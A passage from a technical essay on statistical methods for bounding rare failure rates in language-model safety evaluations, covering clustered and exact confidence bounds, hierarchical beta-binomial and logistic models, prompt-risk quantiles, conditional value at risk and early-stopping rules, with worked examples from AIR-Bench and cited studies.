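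Inspect also offers a Wilson interval, which calculates the standard error at each candidate rate instead of at the observed rate, so its limits never fall below zero. For clustered data, Inspect uses the effective sample size in the formula. With 109 effective responses and an observed rate of 1%, the two-sided interval runs from 0.2% to 5.2%, and the one-sided upper bound is 4.1%. These limits are approximate because matching the variance of 109 independent responses doesn't guarantee the same coverage. *The Exceedance Design Effect* gives a similar warning about its own formula. With no failures, the effective sample size can't be estimated from the data.

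The evaluator can get an exact bound by making the topic the unit of analysis, for example by choosing one response at random from each topic before looking at the outcomes and discarding the rest. If the evaluator drew the topics independently, the 100 remaining responses are independent and each fails with probability R, so the Clopper-Pearson formula applies. In the running example, the most likely result is one failure in 100, which gives an upper bound of 4.7%.

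Another method uses all the responses but records only whether each topic had any failures. The average failure rate can't exceed the expected share of topics with at least one failure, because a topic's failure rate is zero if it had none and at most 1 if it had some. Three of the 100 topics had failures, which gives an exact upper bound of 7.6% on the expected share. This bound is very conservative here because it treats a topic with one failure in 50 responses the same as a topic with 48.

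| Method | 95% upper bound in the running example |
|---|---|
| All 5,000 responses treated as independent | 1.3% |
| Standard error clustered by prompt | 1.5% |
| Standard error clustered by topic | 2.6% |
| Wilson bound with the effective sample size | 4.1% |
| One random response per topic, if one fails | 4.7% |
| Topics with any failure | 7.6% |

Every method that uses the topic as the cluster gives a bound above 2%. The exact bounds are the safest choice for certifying a model when only a few topics have failures, because they don't depend on estimating a variance from one or two topics.

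The two exact methods are most useful when an evaluation finds no failures. Both then give the same upper bound, which comes from the zero-failure formula with the number of topics in place of the number of responses. For 100 topics with no failures, the bound is 3.0%. Treating the 5,000 responses as independent would give 0.06%. To claim a failure rate below 2%, an evaluator needs 149 randomly drawn topics with no failures.

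### A correct bound can hide failing topics

With enough topics, the clustered method can support the developer's claim without any change in the model. Suppose the evaluator tests 1,000 topics instead of 100, and ten of them behave like the failing topic. The observed rate is still 1%, but the standard error falls to 0.30 points and the upper bound to 1.5%, so the evaluator can validly conclude that the pooled rate is below 2%. The model still fails 96% of the time on ten topics, and you can't tell which ones from the rate or its standard error.

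## Hierarchical models of prompt and topic risk

The clustered standard error requires no assumption about how risk varies between topics, but it applies only to the overall rate. A hierarchical model gives each topic or prompt its own risk and treats these risks as draws from a common distribution, which the analyst estimates from the same data. It can therefore identify the topics on which a language model fails and predict the risk on untested topics. These results depend on the assumed shape of the common distribution, and an evaluation with few failures provides little information about that shape.

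### The beta-binomial model

The simplest hierarchical model for failures has three steps, shown here for topics (it works the same way for prompts):

1. Each topic's risk p comes from a Beta distribution with parameters a and b, whose density is proportional to p^(a − 1) × (1 − p)^(b − 1). The mean is a / (a + b) and the intraclass correlation is 1 / (a + b + 1), so risks differ widely when a + b is small.
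2. Given p, the number of failures k in n responses is binomial, with a probability proportional to p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k).
3. Multiplying the two expressions gives the distribution of the topic's risk after the test. It is again a Beta distribution, with parameters a + k and b + n − k.

Updating only requires adding the failures to a and the passes to b. The mean of the new distribution is the estimated risk:

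(a + k) / (a + b + n).

This is a weighted average of the topic's own failure rate, k/n, and the common mean, a / (a + b). The topic's own rate has a weight of n / (a + b + n). Statisticians call this partial pooling, and they call the pull towards the common mean shrinkage. The analyst can estimate a and b by choosing the values that make the observed counts most probable, or can give them their own prior distributions.

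For the 100 topics of the running example, the best fit is about Beta(0.0048, 0.42), which has a mean of 1.1% and a correlation of 0.70. The failing topic, with 48 failures in 50 responses, has an estimated risk of 95%. The estimate is 2.0% for each of the two topics with one failure and about 0.01% for each of the 97 topics with none. An untested topic has an expected risk of 1.1% and a 1.0% chance of having a risk above 50%.

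The estimates for clean topics are much lower than the data on those topics alone would support. Fifty clean responses give an exact upper confidence bound of 5.8%. Under the fitted model, a topic with 50 clean responses has a 99% chance of having a risk below 0.1%, because nearly all the other topics have risks close to zero.

This model does not support the developer's claim of a pooled rate below 2% either. The standard likelihood-ratio approximation gives a 95% upper bound of about 3.3% on the average risk, somewhat above the clustered bound of 2.6%.

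The model can't make up for a failing topic that the sample missed. If two topics had one failure each and the rest had none, the best fit would give every topic the same risk of 0.04%, and the predicted chance of a failing topic among the untested ones would be zero.

### The Beta distribution and AIR-Bench

Broadwater and Broadwater ran the AIR-Bench prompts twice, so a Beta distribution fitted to the run with five responses per prompt can be tested on the run with 150. The fit uses the pooled failure rate and the number of prompts with at least one failure. It gives about Beta(0.044, 0.55) for Qwen and Beta(0.0069, 1.08) for Gemma. The chance that a prompt has no failures in N responses is then the product of

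(b + j) / (a + b + j), for j = 0, 1, …, N − 1.

| Number of prompts | Qwen, predicted | Qwen, observed | Gemma, predicted | Gemma, observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least one failure in 5 responses (used in the fit) | 771 | 771 | 84 | 84 |
| At least one failure in 150 responses | 1,450 | 1,554 | 210 | 290 |
| Passed the short run, failed in the long run | 690 | 790 | 127 | 214 |
| Failed in the short run, passed the long run | 6 | 7 | 1 | 8 |

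The prediction for Qwen is reasonable, at 7% below the observed number. The prediction for Gemma is 28% below it, which suggests that Gemma has more low-risk prompts than the Beta distribution allows.

The fitted distribution for Gemma puts roughly 90 prompts in each tenfold range of risk: 0.1% to 1%, 1% to 10%, and 10% to 100%. About four fifths of the prompts that fail in a short run come from the top range. The short run therefore contains little information about how many prompts have a risk near 1% or below, and the fit estimates that number by extending the curve. The last row of the table supports this. A prompt with a 1% risk has only a 22% chance of producing 150 responses without a failure, so prompts that failed in the short run and then passed 150 times probably have risks below 1%.

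About 100 extra prompts with a 1% risk each would account for Gemma's missing failures while adding only 0.02 percentage points to the pooled rate. False alarms from the judge on about 0.01% of responses would account for them equally well. The discrepancy matters if an evaluator wants to know how many prompts ever fail, but not if they only want the average.

The fit is no more reliable for high risks. It implies that about 130 of Qwen's prompts have a risk above 90%, but that figure comes from the shape of the Beta distribution. The totals alone don't show whether any prompt fails almost every time.

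### How partial pooling can hide a failing topic

Partial pooling is useful when the groups are similar. If every prompt has a risk close to 1%, one failure in five responses is due to chance, and the raw rate of 20% is far too high. Using a Beta(1, 99) distribution for the prompt risks would give an estimate of 1.9%, which is much closer to the true risk.

The same calculation goes wrong when a few groups are very different from the rest. These two distributions both have a mean of 1%:

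| Distribution of risk | Estimate after one failure in one response | Estimate after five failures in five | Consecutive failures needed for an estimate of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 99) | 2.0% | 5.7% | 98 |
| Beta(0.01, 0.99) | 50.5% | 83.5% | 1 |

A Beta(1, 99) prior has the same effect as 100 earlier responses with one failure, so five new responses hardly change the estimate. A Beta(0.01, 0.99) prior has the weight of a single earlier response. It describes a population in which nearly every prompt's risk is close to 0 or 1, so one failure is strong evidence of a high-risk prompt.

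An analyst who fixed a Beta(1, 99) prior in advance for the running example would estimate the failing topic's risk at 33%, although the model failed in 96% of responses on that topic. The topic would still rank first, but it would not be flagged under a rule that requires an estimated risk above 50%.

When the analyst estimates the spread from the data, a topic this extreme normally widens the fitted distribution. The danger is greatest when the analyst fixes the spread, gives it a narrow prior, or has only a few responses on the failing topic. Reporting each topic's raw counts next to its pooled estimate is an easy safeguard.

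### Logistic models with random effects

The beta-binomial model has one level of grouping. To separate topics from the prompts within them, analysts usually work with log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value. A risk of 1% has log-odds of −4.6, a risk of 50% has log-odds of 0, and a risk of 96% has log-odds of 3.2. The logistic model with random effects is

log-odds of prompt i's risk = μ + u_topic + v_i.

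Here μ is a common level, u_topic is a shift shared by all prompts on a topic, and v_i is a shift for one prompt. The shifts are the random effects. They usually come from two normal distributions with mean zero, and the analyst estimates both standard deviations. For an untested topic, the analyst draws new shifts from the fitted distributions and converts the results back into risks. Like the beta-binomial model, this model gives a risk for each topic, a measure of spread and a prediction for untested topics, but it estimates separate spreads for topics and prompts. It can also include a shift for each language, even though the same language can appear in many topics.

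Converting μ into a probability gives the risk of the typical prompt, whose shifts are both zero. Half of all prompts have a lower risk. When failures are rare, this is below the average risk. Take a typical risk of 0.1%. Raising the log-odds by 2 increases the risk to 0.73%, while lowering them by 2 reduces it to 0.01%, so the increases outweigh the decreases in the average. The gap grows quickly with the total standard deviation of the log-odds:

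| Standard deviation of the log-odds | Risk of the typical prompt | Average risk |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10% | 0.10% |
| 1 | 0.10% | 0.16% |
| 2 | 0.10% | 0.64% |
| 3 | 0.10% | 2.5% |

If the standard deviation is 3, a developer could truthfully report a typical risk of 0.1% for a model whose pooled rate exceeds a 2% limit. Regression software normally prints μ, so an analyst who wants the pooled rate has to average the risk over the random effects.

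In the running example, the typical risk is almost meaningless. With a normal shift for each topic, the best fit has μ at about −19 and a standard deviation of about 7.6. The typical topic then has a risk below one in 100 million, while the average risk is 0.7%. The normal curve has to be extremely wide to include a topic with log-odds of 3.2 when nearly all the others are far below zero.

### Mixtures and predictive checks

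A mixture model describes such data more naturally. It assumes that each topic belongs to a failing group with probability π and otherwise to a low-risk group. In the running example, the best fit has π = 1%, with a failure risk of 96% in the failing group and 0.04% in the low-risk group. If a single response to a new topic failed, there would then be a 96% chance that the topic belongs to the failing group.

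| Distribution of topic risk | Average risk | Estimated risk on the failing topic | Chance that an untested topic has a risk above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 99), fixed in advance | 1.0% | 33% | Practically zero |
| Beta, fitted | 1.1% | 95% | 1.0% |
| Normal on the log-odds scale, fitted | 0.7% | 95% | 0.6% |
| Two groups, fitted | 1.0% | 96% | 1.0% |

The failing topic is clear in all three fitted models, because 50 responses outweigh the pooling. The models' predictions for untested topics look similar, but all depend on that one topic. If the two groups are known, π is the share of failing topics, and observing one failing topic in 100 gives an upper confidence bound of 4.7% on π. With a risk of 96% in the failing group, the average risk could be as high as 4.5%.

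When each prompt has only a few responses, the data may not distinguish between different mixtures. Models C and D from the earlier comparison are both two-group mixtures and give identical results for two responses per prompt, but only D has prompts that always fail. An analyst who includes a group with near-certain failure will usually get an estimate of its size, even if the data cannot distinguish that group from a larger one with moderate risk.

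A posterior predictive check compares a fitted model with the data. The analyst draws parameter values from the posterior distribution, simulates new data sets from them, and checks whether some feature of the real data would be unusual among the simulations. The feature should matter for the claim. The number of topics that fail almost every time is a better choice than the pooled rate, which nearly any fitted model reproduces. Beta(1, 99) fails the check on the number of such topics because it gives a topic about a one in 10^30 chance of having a risk above 50%.

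The check is less decisive for the fitted models. In the running example, no topic had between 3 and 46 failures. The fitted Beta distribution predicts about two such topics, and the fitted normal predicts about 1.5. The chance of seeing none is about 15% under the Beta and 22% under the normal, so 100 topics aren't enough to reject either shape.

A second run with more responses is a stronger test, as the AIR-Bench comparison shows.

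### Applications to accuracy

Researchers have mostly used these models to study correct answers and completed tasks. *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework and software from UK AISI for fitting hierarchical models to evaluation results. In its first example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered 1,257 coding questions and 6,768 reasoning questions. Its estimated accuracy was 47% for coding (95% interval 44% to 49%) and 84% for reasoning (83% to 85%).

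Luettgau and colleagues say that ordinary standard errors are misleadingly narrow next to these intervals, but they are comparing one standard error with a 95% interval. Ordinary 95% intervals for the same data would be almost identical to these, running from 44% to 50% and from 83% to 85%. Partial pooling can do little to improve the estimates because each of the two domains has thousands of questions.

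Counting every question equally gives an overall accuracy of 78%, while the hierarchical model gives a lower estimate, midway between the accuracies for the two domains. Luettgau and colleagues consider 78% an overestimate because reasoning questions outnumber those in the other domain. As with equally weighted clusters, which estimate is better depends on whether the number of questions in each domain reflects how people use the AI model.

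Their priors would need changing for a safety evaluation. In the examples with coding and reasoning questions, the prior on the standard deviation of the domain effects puts 95% of its probability below 0.2 on the log-odds scale. If the typical risk were 1%, a standard deviation of 0.2 would put 95% of topics between about 0.7% and 1.5%. A topic with five failures in five responses would then get an estimated risk of only 1.2%. The data can overcome such a prior when there are thousands of answers per domain.

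Another example in *HiBayES* is closer to the pattern in safety data. Four models attempted the 165 tasks in GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants that use tools, with ten attempts per task in each setup. On most tasks, the models either always succeeded or always failed. A beta-binomial model had higher estimated accuracy on new data than a binomial one. *HiBayES* recommends beta-binomial models for such evaluations and mentions posterior predictive checks, but doesn't demonstrate one.

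They also propose calling two models equivalent when the narrower of their intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule is risky for safety claims because a small test produces a wide interval. If every failure rate is equally likely beforehand, five clean responses give a 95% interval from 0% to 39%. That interval could contain the whole interval of a well-tested model that fails 1% of the time, or of one that fails 30% of the time, so the rule could call the barely tested model equivalent to either.

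In the NIST report *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic models with random effects to the results of 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard and Global-MMLU Lite. According to NIST's summary, when the statistical model is well specified, its estimates of accuracy on similar questions are close to simple averages but have narrower intervals. These models make more assumptions than averages do, but analysts can check some of them.

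The approach can also distinguish between tasks with similar average scores. A set of the tested models scored about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one involving questions about simple tables and the other judging whether arguments are logically valid. On the table questions, the models were more consistent from one attempt to the next, but their performance varied more from question to question. If the outcomes were failures, the table task would be closer to model B and the logic task closer to model A.

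The narrower intervals may not carry over to safety evaluations. At around 83% accuracy, many questions get both right and wrong answers, which help to estimate how much difficulty varies. But when only 1% of responses are failures, nearly all prompts have no failures, so the predicted number of very risky prompts depends largely on the assumed normal curve.

### Refusals without partial pooling

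*Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (Kher, Wu and colleagues, 2026) includes a case study of safety failures. The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-4o mini at temperature 1 on 100 harmful prompts from the JailbreakBench benchmark. Each prompt included an instruction to begin the answer with a sentence of compliance. They marked direct refusals and checked the remaining responses by hand.

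They gave every prompt the same Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior and updated it by adding that prompt's counts, without estimating a common distribution. This avoids shrinkage towards the other prompts' results. From the 100 separate distributions, they calculated the number of prompts with a refusal rate above 95% with an exact formula, and simulated the average refusal rate and the worst prompt's refusal rate.

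Across at least 100 stored responses per prompt, the model refused 95 of the 100 prompts more than 95% of the time. But there was a 90% probability that it refused at least one prompt less than 2% of the time. This is more direct evidence of near-certain failure than the AIR-Bench totals, though it comes from one small model released in 2024.

Leaving out partial pooling is a problem when there are few responses per prompt. Suppose that all 100 prompts passed on each of their five responses. With these priors, the highest prompt risk would have a median of about 50%, despite 500 responses without a failure. Each prompt has a 0.7% chance of a risk above 50%, so with 100 independent prompts there is about a 50% chance that at least one has a risk that high. With 50 clean responses per prompt, the median would fall to about 7%.

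The estimates also depend heavily on the choice of prior. After five refusals in five responses, a Beta(1, 1) prior gives a 26% chance that the refusal rate is above 95%, while a Beta(0.1, 0.1) prior gives about 89%. Kher and colleagues compared five priors on the refusal data and found that, with five responses per prompt, the average error in the estimated number of prompts above the 95% threshold differed between priors by as much as 60 prompts out of 100.

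Their method chooses the next prompt to test based on how much another response should reduce the uncertainty about that number. On GAIA, it needed 40% to 67% fewer responses to reach a given accuracy, depending on the threshold. On the refusal data, it needed 54% to 84% fewer at thresholds of 80% or lower, but it saved none at the 95% threshold because nearly every prompt needed many responses to confirm a refusal rate that high.

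Kher and colleagues treat the 100 prompts as a fixed set, so their results don't extend to other harmful requests. They suggest that future work use hierarchical models and account for the sampling of prompts. Llewellyn and colleagues also test security failures with a Bayesian model, but their model completely pools prompts with similar text within each inferred cluster.

### Stopping early when failures are rare

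Evaluators can also use Bayesian models to decide when they have enough data. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from UK AISI that stops testing once the interval around a score is narrower than a chosen width. In nine trials with 200 questions and ten responses to each, stopping early removed 57% to 97% of the planned responses and changed the scores by an average of 0.6 percentage points. The trials measured accuracy and writing quality, and the lowest score was about 5%.

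A run of clean responses quickly produces a narrow interval, so a simple stopping rule could end a safety test before it reaches the failing topic. As a safeguard, Pilditch's software multiplies the width of the interval by five before comparing it with the limit when the score is below 1%. None of the nine trials triggered this safeguard, but Pilditch reports a separate test of it.

In the running example, suppose the evaluator takes the 1,000 prompts in random order, with one response to each, and stops when a 97% interval is narrower than 5 percentage points. If the interval is a simple binomial one and no failures have appeared, this takes about 70 responses. A random sample of that size misses the failing topic about half the time. With the safeguard active, the evaluator needs about 350 responses, and the chance of missing the topic falls to 1.3%.

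Random order is essential. If the evaluator collected all 50 responses on one topic before moving to the next, 350 responses would cover seven topics and miss the failing one 93% of the time. Pilditch recommends shuffling the prompts when their order might matter, but Inspect doesn't shuffle them by default.

The safeguard also depends on how the evaluator codes outcomes, because it applies only to scores near zero. It works if a failure counts as 1. But if a safe response counts as 1, a model that rarely fails scores close to 100%, and the software can stop without the extra caution.

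Pilditch warns that shrinkage can make intervals too narrow when scores are close to 0% or 100%. In a simulation with scores away from these extremes, nominal 94% intervals from both a logistic and a beta-binomial model still contained the true population average only about 80% of the time. In Bowyer and colleagues' simulation, intervals from their clustered Bayesian model had coverage close to the nominal level.

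The likely cause is that the software treats the tested items as a fixed list rather than a sample. It averages their estimated risks, so its interval leaves out the variation from drawing different items. In Pilditch's simulation, the items' risks came from a Beta distribution with a + b = 10, and each item had ten responses. With these settings, variation between items and variation within them contribute equally to the error in the average. An interval that allows only for variation within items would contain the population average about 82% of the time, close to the result Pilditch reports.

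The software fitted the logistic model more reliably than the beta-binomial model. When the true rate was exactly 0% or 100%, the fitting algorithm produced eight warnings of numerical problems for the logistic model and 73,646 for the beta-binomial, which is why Pilditch chose the logistic model. This is a practical reason to use the logistic model for an evaluation with very few failures, but it is not evidence that a normal curve correctly describes the riskiest prompts.

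## Claims about the share of prompts above a risk level

A hierarchical model can estimate the share of prompts that are very risky, but when failures are rare, the estimate depends largely on the distribution of risk the analyst assumed. An evaluator can avoid that assumption by directly testing a claim about the share, such as "With 95% confidence, at least 99% of the prompts in the population have a risk below 1%."

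### Three numbers in one claim

The 1% is a level of prompt risk, the 99% is the share of the prompt population that must lie below that level, and the 95% is the confidence level. Equivalently, the 99% prompt-risk quantile (the risk level that 99% of prompts do not exceed) is below 1%. Statisticians call an upper confidence bound on a quantile a tolerance limit.

A bound on the average risk neither implies the quantile claim nor follows from it. If 99% of prompts have a risk just under 1% and the rest always fail, the quantile claim is true but the average is almost 2%. If every prompt has a risk of exactly 1%, the average is lower, at 1%, but the quantile claim is false.

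A quantile of single-response outcomes also doesn't measure the share of prompts above a risk level. If a failure counts as 1 and a pass as 0, every quantile is 0 or 1. The 99% quantile is 1 when the pooled failure rate is above 1% and 0 otherwise, so it only gives information about the average failure rate.

Model A, with a risk of 1% on every prompt, and model B, which always fails on one prompt in a hundred and never on the rest, show the difference:

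| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average prompt risk | 1% | 1% |
| 99% quantile of single-response outcomes | 0 | 0 |
| 99% prompt-risk quantile | 1% | 0% |
| 99.5% prompt-risk quantile | 1% | 100% |
| Average risk over the worst 1% of prompts | 1% | 100% |

Model A narrowly fails the example claim, and model B meets it.

### A test that allows no failures

Let s be the share of prompts with a risk of at least t. An evaluator draws n prompts independently, collects m responses to each, and makes the claim only if no response fails. A prompt with a risk of t or more fails at least once in m responses with a probability of at least 1 − (1 − t)^m. The chance that the whole evaluation is clean is therefore at most

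[1 − s × (1 − (1 − t)^m)]^n.

The hardest case to detect is a model for which exactly 1% of prompts have a risk of exactly 1% and the others never fail. Setting s and t to 1% and the expression to 0.05 gives, by the rule of three,

n ≈ 3 / (0.01 × (1 − 0.99^m)).

| Responses per prompt | Prompts needed | Total responses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29,956 | 29,956 |
| 5 | 6,112 | 30,560 |
| 50 | 757 | 37,850 |
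| 299 | 314 | 93,886 |
| Unlimited | 299 | Unlimited |

Collecting one response per prompt requires the fewest responses in total. In the hardest case, a response to a new prompt has a one in 10,000 chance of being a failure. The 299th response to the same prompt has only a one in 200,000 chance of being that prompt's first failure, because most of the risky prompts would have failed already. But if experts have to write each prompt, testing 314 prompts with 299 responses each could cost less.

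With one response per prompt, the test checks only the average risk across prompts. Passing it shows that the pooled rate is below 0.01%, which by Markov's inequality means that at most 1% of prompts have a risk of 1% or more. A model can easily meet the claim and still fail this test. If every prompt had a risk of 0.1%, a tenth of the permitted level, the evaluator would expect about 30 failures in the single-response test and 94 in the test with 299 responses per prompt.

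A test that tolerates occasional failures needs more responses to each prompt. For example, the evaluator could collect 1,000 responses to each of 320 prompts and flag any prompt with six or more failures. A prompt with a 1% risk has a 93% chance of being flagged, and one with a 0.1% risk has about a 0.06% chance. If the evaluator flags no prompts, the data support the claim at 95% confidence. The model with a 0.1% risk on every prompt would pass about 83% of the time, but the test uses 320,000 responses.

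### What single responses can't show

If three of the 29,956 single responses fail, the upper confidence bound on the pooled failure rate is about 0.026%. The share of prompts with a risk of 1% or more could then be as high as 2.6%, so the evaluator cannot make the claim.

The three failures could come from a population in which one prompt in 10,000 always fails, which is well within the claim's limit, or from one in which one prompt in a hundred fails 1% of the time, which is right at the limit. As with models A and B, one response per prompt can't distinguish the two populations, so an evaluator who expects some failures should plan from the start to collect repeated responses.

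### Observed fractions exaggerate the spread

Even with several responses per prompt, the fraction of responses that failed can be far from the prompt's risk. Every prompt has a risk of 1% with model A. If the evaluator collects five responses per prompt, about 95.1% of prompts will have no failures, 4.8% will have one and 0.1% will have two. Treating each prompt's failure fraction as its risk would lead the evaluator to conclude wrongly that nearly 5% of prompts have a risk of 20% or more.

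Chance variation among the m responses to each prompt makes the variance of the observed fractions larger than that of the true risks by the average of p(1 − p)/m. Model A's true risks are all the same, but its observed fractions have a standard deviation of 4.4 percentage points. Adding prompts makes the estimate of this exaggerated spread more precise but doesn't reduce the exaggeration.

### Recovering the distribution of risk

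Tian and colleagues show how to remove much of this noise when there are many prompts. Their method has two steps:

1. Estimate the averages of p, p², and so on up to p^m. For the average of p², for instance, take every pair of responses to the same prompt and find the share of pairs in which both failed, then average over prompts.
2. Divide the range from 0 to 1 into a fine grid, and find the distribution on that grid whose averages come closest to the estimates.

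With enough prompts, the average error of their method (the distance between estimated and true risks) shrinks in proportion to 1/m, while the error of the raw fractions can shrink as slowly as 1/√m. But the number of prompts needed for the 1/m rate grows exponentially with m, because estimates of the higher powers are noisy.

Unlike this method, the maximum likelihood method of Vinayak and colleagues still works when m is large compared with the logarithm of the number of prompts, but its error then falls more slowly, roughly as 1/√m. Many distributions can fit the counts equally well, though, so a program that prints only one may make the result look more certain than it is.

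With five responses per prompt, neither guarantee is tight enough to support a safety claim. The first term in Tian and colleagues' bound on the error is alone 63 percentage points. The guarantees hold for every possible distribution, so the methods may be far more accurate in practice, but even an average error of 1 point is too large to determine how many prompts have a risk above 1%.

Working out the range of shares that the counts allow is often more useful. The AIR-Bench results for Gemma are an example. Broadwater and Broadwater generated the run with 150 responses per prompt separately from the run with five, so the two sets of counts are independent samples of the same prompt risks. A prompt with a risk below 1% is at least 16 times as likely to fail at least once in 150 responses as in five. Since 290 prompts failed in the 150-response run, prompts with risks below 1% should account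 for at most about 18 of the 84 that failed in the five-response run. At least about 66 prompts, or 1.2% of the benchmark, should therefore have risks of 1% or more.

The long run also gives an upper limit on the share of prompts above a 1% risk. A prompt at that level has a 78% chance of failing at least once in 150 responses, so with 290 failing prompts, the limit is about 370 prompts, or 6.5%. These limits ignore sampling error and mistakes by the judge. Still, Gemma probably misses the 99% target on this benchmark, despite a pooled failure rate of 0.63%.

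### The running example

In the running example, the model failed at least four times out of five on each of 10 prompts out of 1,000. If the prompts were independent draws, the Clopper-Pearson formula would give an upper bound of 1.7% on the share of prompts with this many failures. But all ten prompts are on one topic, so the calculation should count topics rather than prompts, and one failing topic in 100 gives an upper bound of 4.7%.

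The data are much less informative about prompts with a risk near 1%, since such prompts rarely fail in five responses. To bound their share, the evaluator can divide an upper bound on the share of prompts with any failure by the chance that a prompt at the chosen risk level fails at least once in five responses. Twelve of the 1,000 prompts had a failure, which gives an upper bound of 1.9% before the division. With topics as the unit, this bound is 7.6%, as calculated earlier.

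| Prompt risk of at least | Chance of a failure in five responses | Largest share, if prompts are independent | Largest share, if topics are the unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.9% | 40% | No limit |
| 10% | 41% | 4.7% | 18% |
| 50% | 97% | 2.0% | 7.8% |

None of these bounds supports a claim about 99% of prompts. With topics as the unit, the evaluator can claim with 95% confidence only that at least 92% of prompts have a risk below 50%.

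### Quantile risk control

Machine-learning researchers have developed more general tools for bounding quantiles. These tools start from a loss for each case, which can be any score with a known range, such as a toxicity score between 0 and 1. Snell, Zollo and colleagues (2022), in *Quantile Risk Control*, bound the whole distribution of losses at once:

1. Sort the n observed losses from lowest to highest.
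2. For each one, calculate a share of the population that has a loss no higher than this. The shares are low enough that all of them hold together with 95% confidence.
3. Give the rest of the population the highest losses that these shares allow. Anything beyond the largest observed loss gets the maximum possible loss.

The result is an upper bound on every quantile, and therefore on any weighted average of quantiles. Two measures of this kind have names from finance. Value at risk at the 99% level is the 99% quantile of the loss, and conditional value at risk at the same level is the mean loss over the worst 1% of cases.

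The method of calculating the shares makes a large difference at the extremes. A classic method, the Dvoretzky-Kiefer-Wolfowitz inequality, subtracts the same margin at every risk level. With 1,000 prompts the margin is 3.9 percentage points, so the upper bound on the 99% quantile is 100% regardless of the data, and a bound below 100% requires about 15,000 prompts. If the evaluator knows each prompt's risk exactly and cares only about the 99% quantile, 299 prompts are enough, because the highest of 299 risks is at or above that quantile 95% of the time. Snell and colleagues use statistics that are more sensitive in the tail and adapt one of them to conditional value at risk.

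In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) apply these bounds to language models. By "prompt" they mean the instructions and examples that an operator adds to every user's query. Their method keeps the candidate prompts for which the bound on a chosen risk is low enough. In their illustration, a company has 25 candidates and wants 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of responses have a toxicity score below 0.05.

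If every response to one candidate scored below 0.05, 39 responses would be enough for that claim. To keep the chance of any error across all 25 candidates at 5%, the company could divide the 5% by 25. It would then need 80 clean responses per candidate.

The quantile in this illustration is taken over single responses, so it combines differences between queries with chance variation among responses to the same query. This works for a toxicity score, which can take many values, but it can't show whether the 7.5% of responses above the limit come from a few users' queries or from everyone's. Showing that would require defining the loss as the risk of each query, which means collecting repeated responses to each query.

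### The worst 1%

A claim about 99% of prompts does not limit the failure rate on the other 1%. Model B meets the example claim even though it fails every time on the prompts the claim leaves out. In the running example, the failing topic makes up exactly 1% of prompts, so the developer could truthfully claim that 99% of prompts have low risk while the model fails in 96% of responses on that topic.

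The objection is correct, and *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2025) makes the same criticism of quantiles in general. One answer is to raise the share, for example by claiming that 99.99% of prompts have a risk below 1%. This would make the share of prompts left uncovered a hundred times smaller, but it would take about three million single responses with no failures.

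Conditional value at risk is a better answer, because it averages over the worst prompts instead of leaving them out. The average risk over the worst 1% of prompts can't exceed the pooled rate divided by 0.01. The 29,956 clean single responses bound the pooled rate at 0.01%, so they also bound this average at 1%, which is a stronger claim and requires no more responses.

Even if the test with 314 prompts and 299 responses each finds no failures, the average risk over the worst 1% of prompts could still be as high as 95%. This is because, if 0.95% of prompts always failed, a sample of 314 would include none of them 5% of the time. When an evaluator expects no failures and has a limited number of responses, this is a strong reason to use them on new prompts.

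When there are failures, conditional value at risk has another advantage over a quantile. Chance variation in the observed fractions can make a quantile look too low. With five responses per prompt from model A, the 90% quantile of the observed fractions is zero, although every prompt has a risk of 1%. But spreading values out around the same mean can't lower the average of the highest values, so a valid upper bound on the conditional value at risk of the observed fractions is also valid for the prompt risks. The bound can be very loose, since the worst 1% of model A's observed fractions would average 22%.

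Even when the conditional value at risk is low, a small group of prompts can have a high failure rate. If the worst 1% of prompts have an average risk of 1%, the model could still fail every time on a topic that makes up 0.01% of the population. A developer who cares about a topic that small has to test it separately.

### Controlling the worst cases

Chen and colleagues use conditional value at risk to adjust a system as well as measure it. For each prompt, the model generates several responses, and an automated judge scores their toxicity. The system discards responses that score above a cutoff and declines to answer if none remain. The loss for a prompt is the worst human rating among the remaining responses. The method estimates the conditional value at risk for each cutoff, adds a margin for sampling error, and picks the most permissive cutoff that keeps the total below a target.

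They tested this on 10,000 prompts that tend to provoke toxic text, with 40 responses to each from Meta's Llama 2 7B. A toxicity classifier stood in for the human raters, and versions of it retrained on biased data served as the judge. The method kept the average over the worst 10%, 25% and 50% of prompts at or below the target on held-out prompts, and it was less conservative than bounds like those of Snell and colleagues. When the judge's scores matched the simulated human ratings less closely, the system had to generate more responses to find an acceptable one.

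The guarantee holds only approximately, in large samples, because the margin relies on a normal approximation. In *Occupancy-based Quantile Risk Control*, Shi, Xi and colleagues (2026) found that it can fall short in smaller samples. With 200 cases for setting the cutoff, Chen and colleagues' method kept the conditional value at risk below the target in only about 84% of 1,000 repetitions, which Shi and colleagues count as a failure. Snell and colleagues' bounds succeeded every time but were far too cautious.

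Shi and colleagues' own method sorts the 200 losses, which divide the possible range into 201 intervals. If future cases come from the same population, every way of distributing them among the intervals is equally likely. The method simulates many such distributions, places each future loss at the top of its interval, and takes a high quantile of the resulting risks. It met the target in 93% to 96% of repetitions for conditional value at risk and came closer to the target than the cautious bounds did.

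Their experiments covered medical images, photographs and the emotions in online comments, but not harmful responses. Rare failures would also be harder to handle. The top interval runs from the largest observed loss to the maximum possible loss. After 200 prompts with no failures, the method must still allow for about 1.5% of future prompts failing completely, so it can't rule out a 100% average failure rate over the worst 1% of prompts. No method can avoid this without an assumption about prompts riskier than any in the sample.

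### Forecasting the highest risks

Jones and colleagues make such an assumption so that they can use a test of a few hundred queries to forecast the highest prompt risk among many thousands. They start from the idea that prompts can come measurably close to failure without failing. If the risks of the highest-scoring prompts in a small test follow a regular pattern, an analyst can extend the pattern to rarer prompts.

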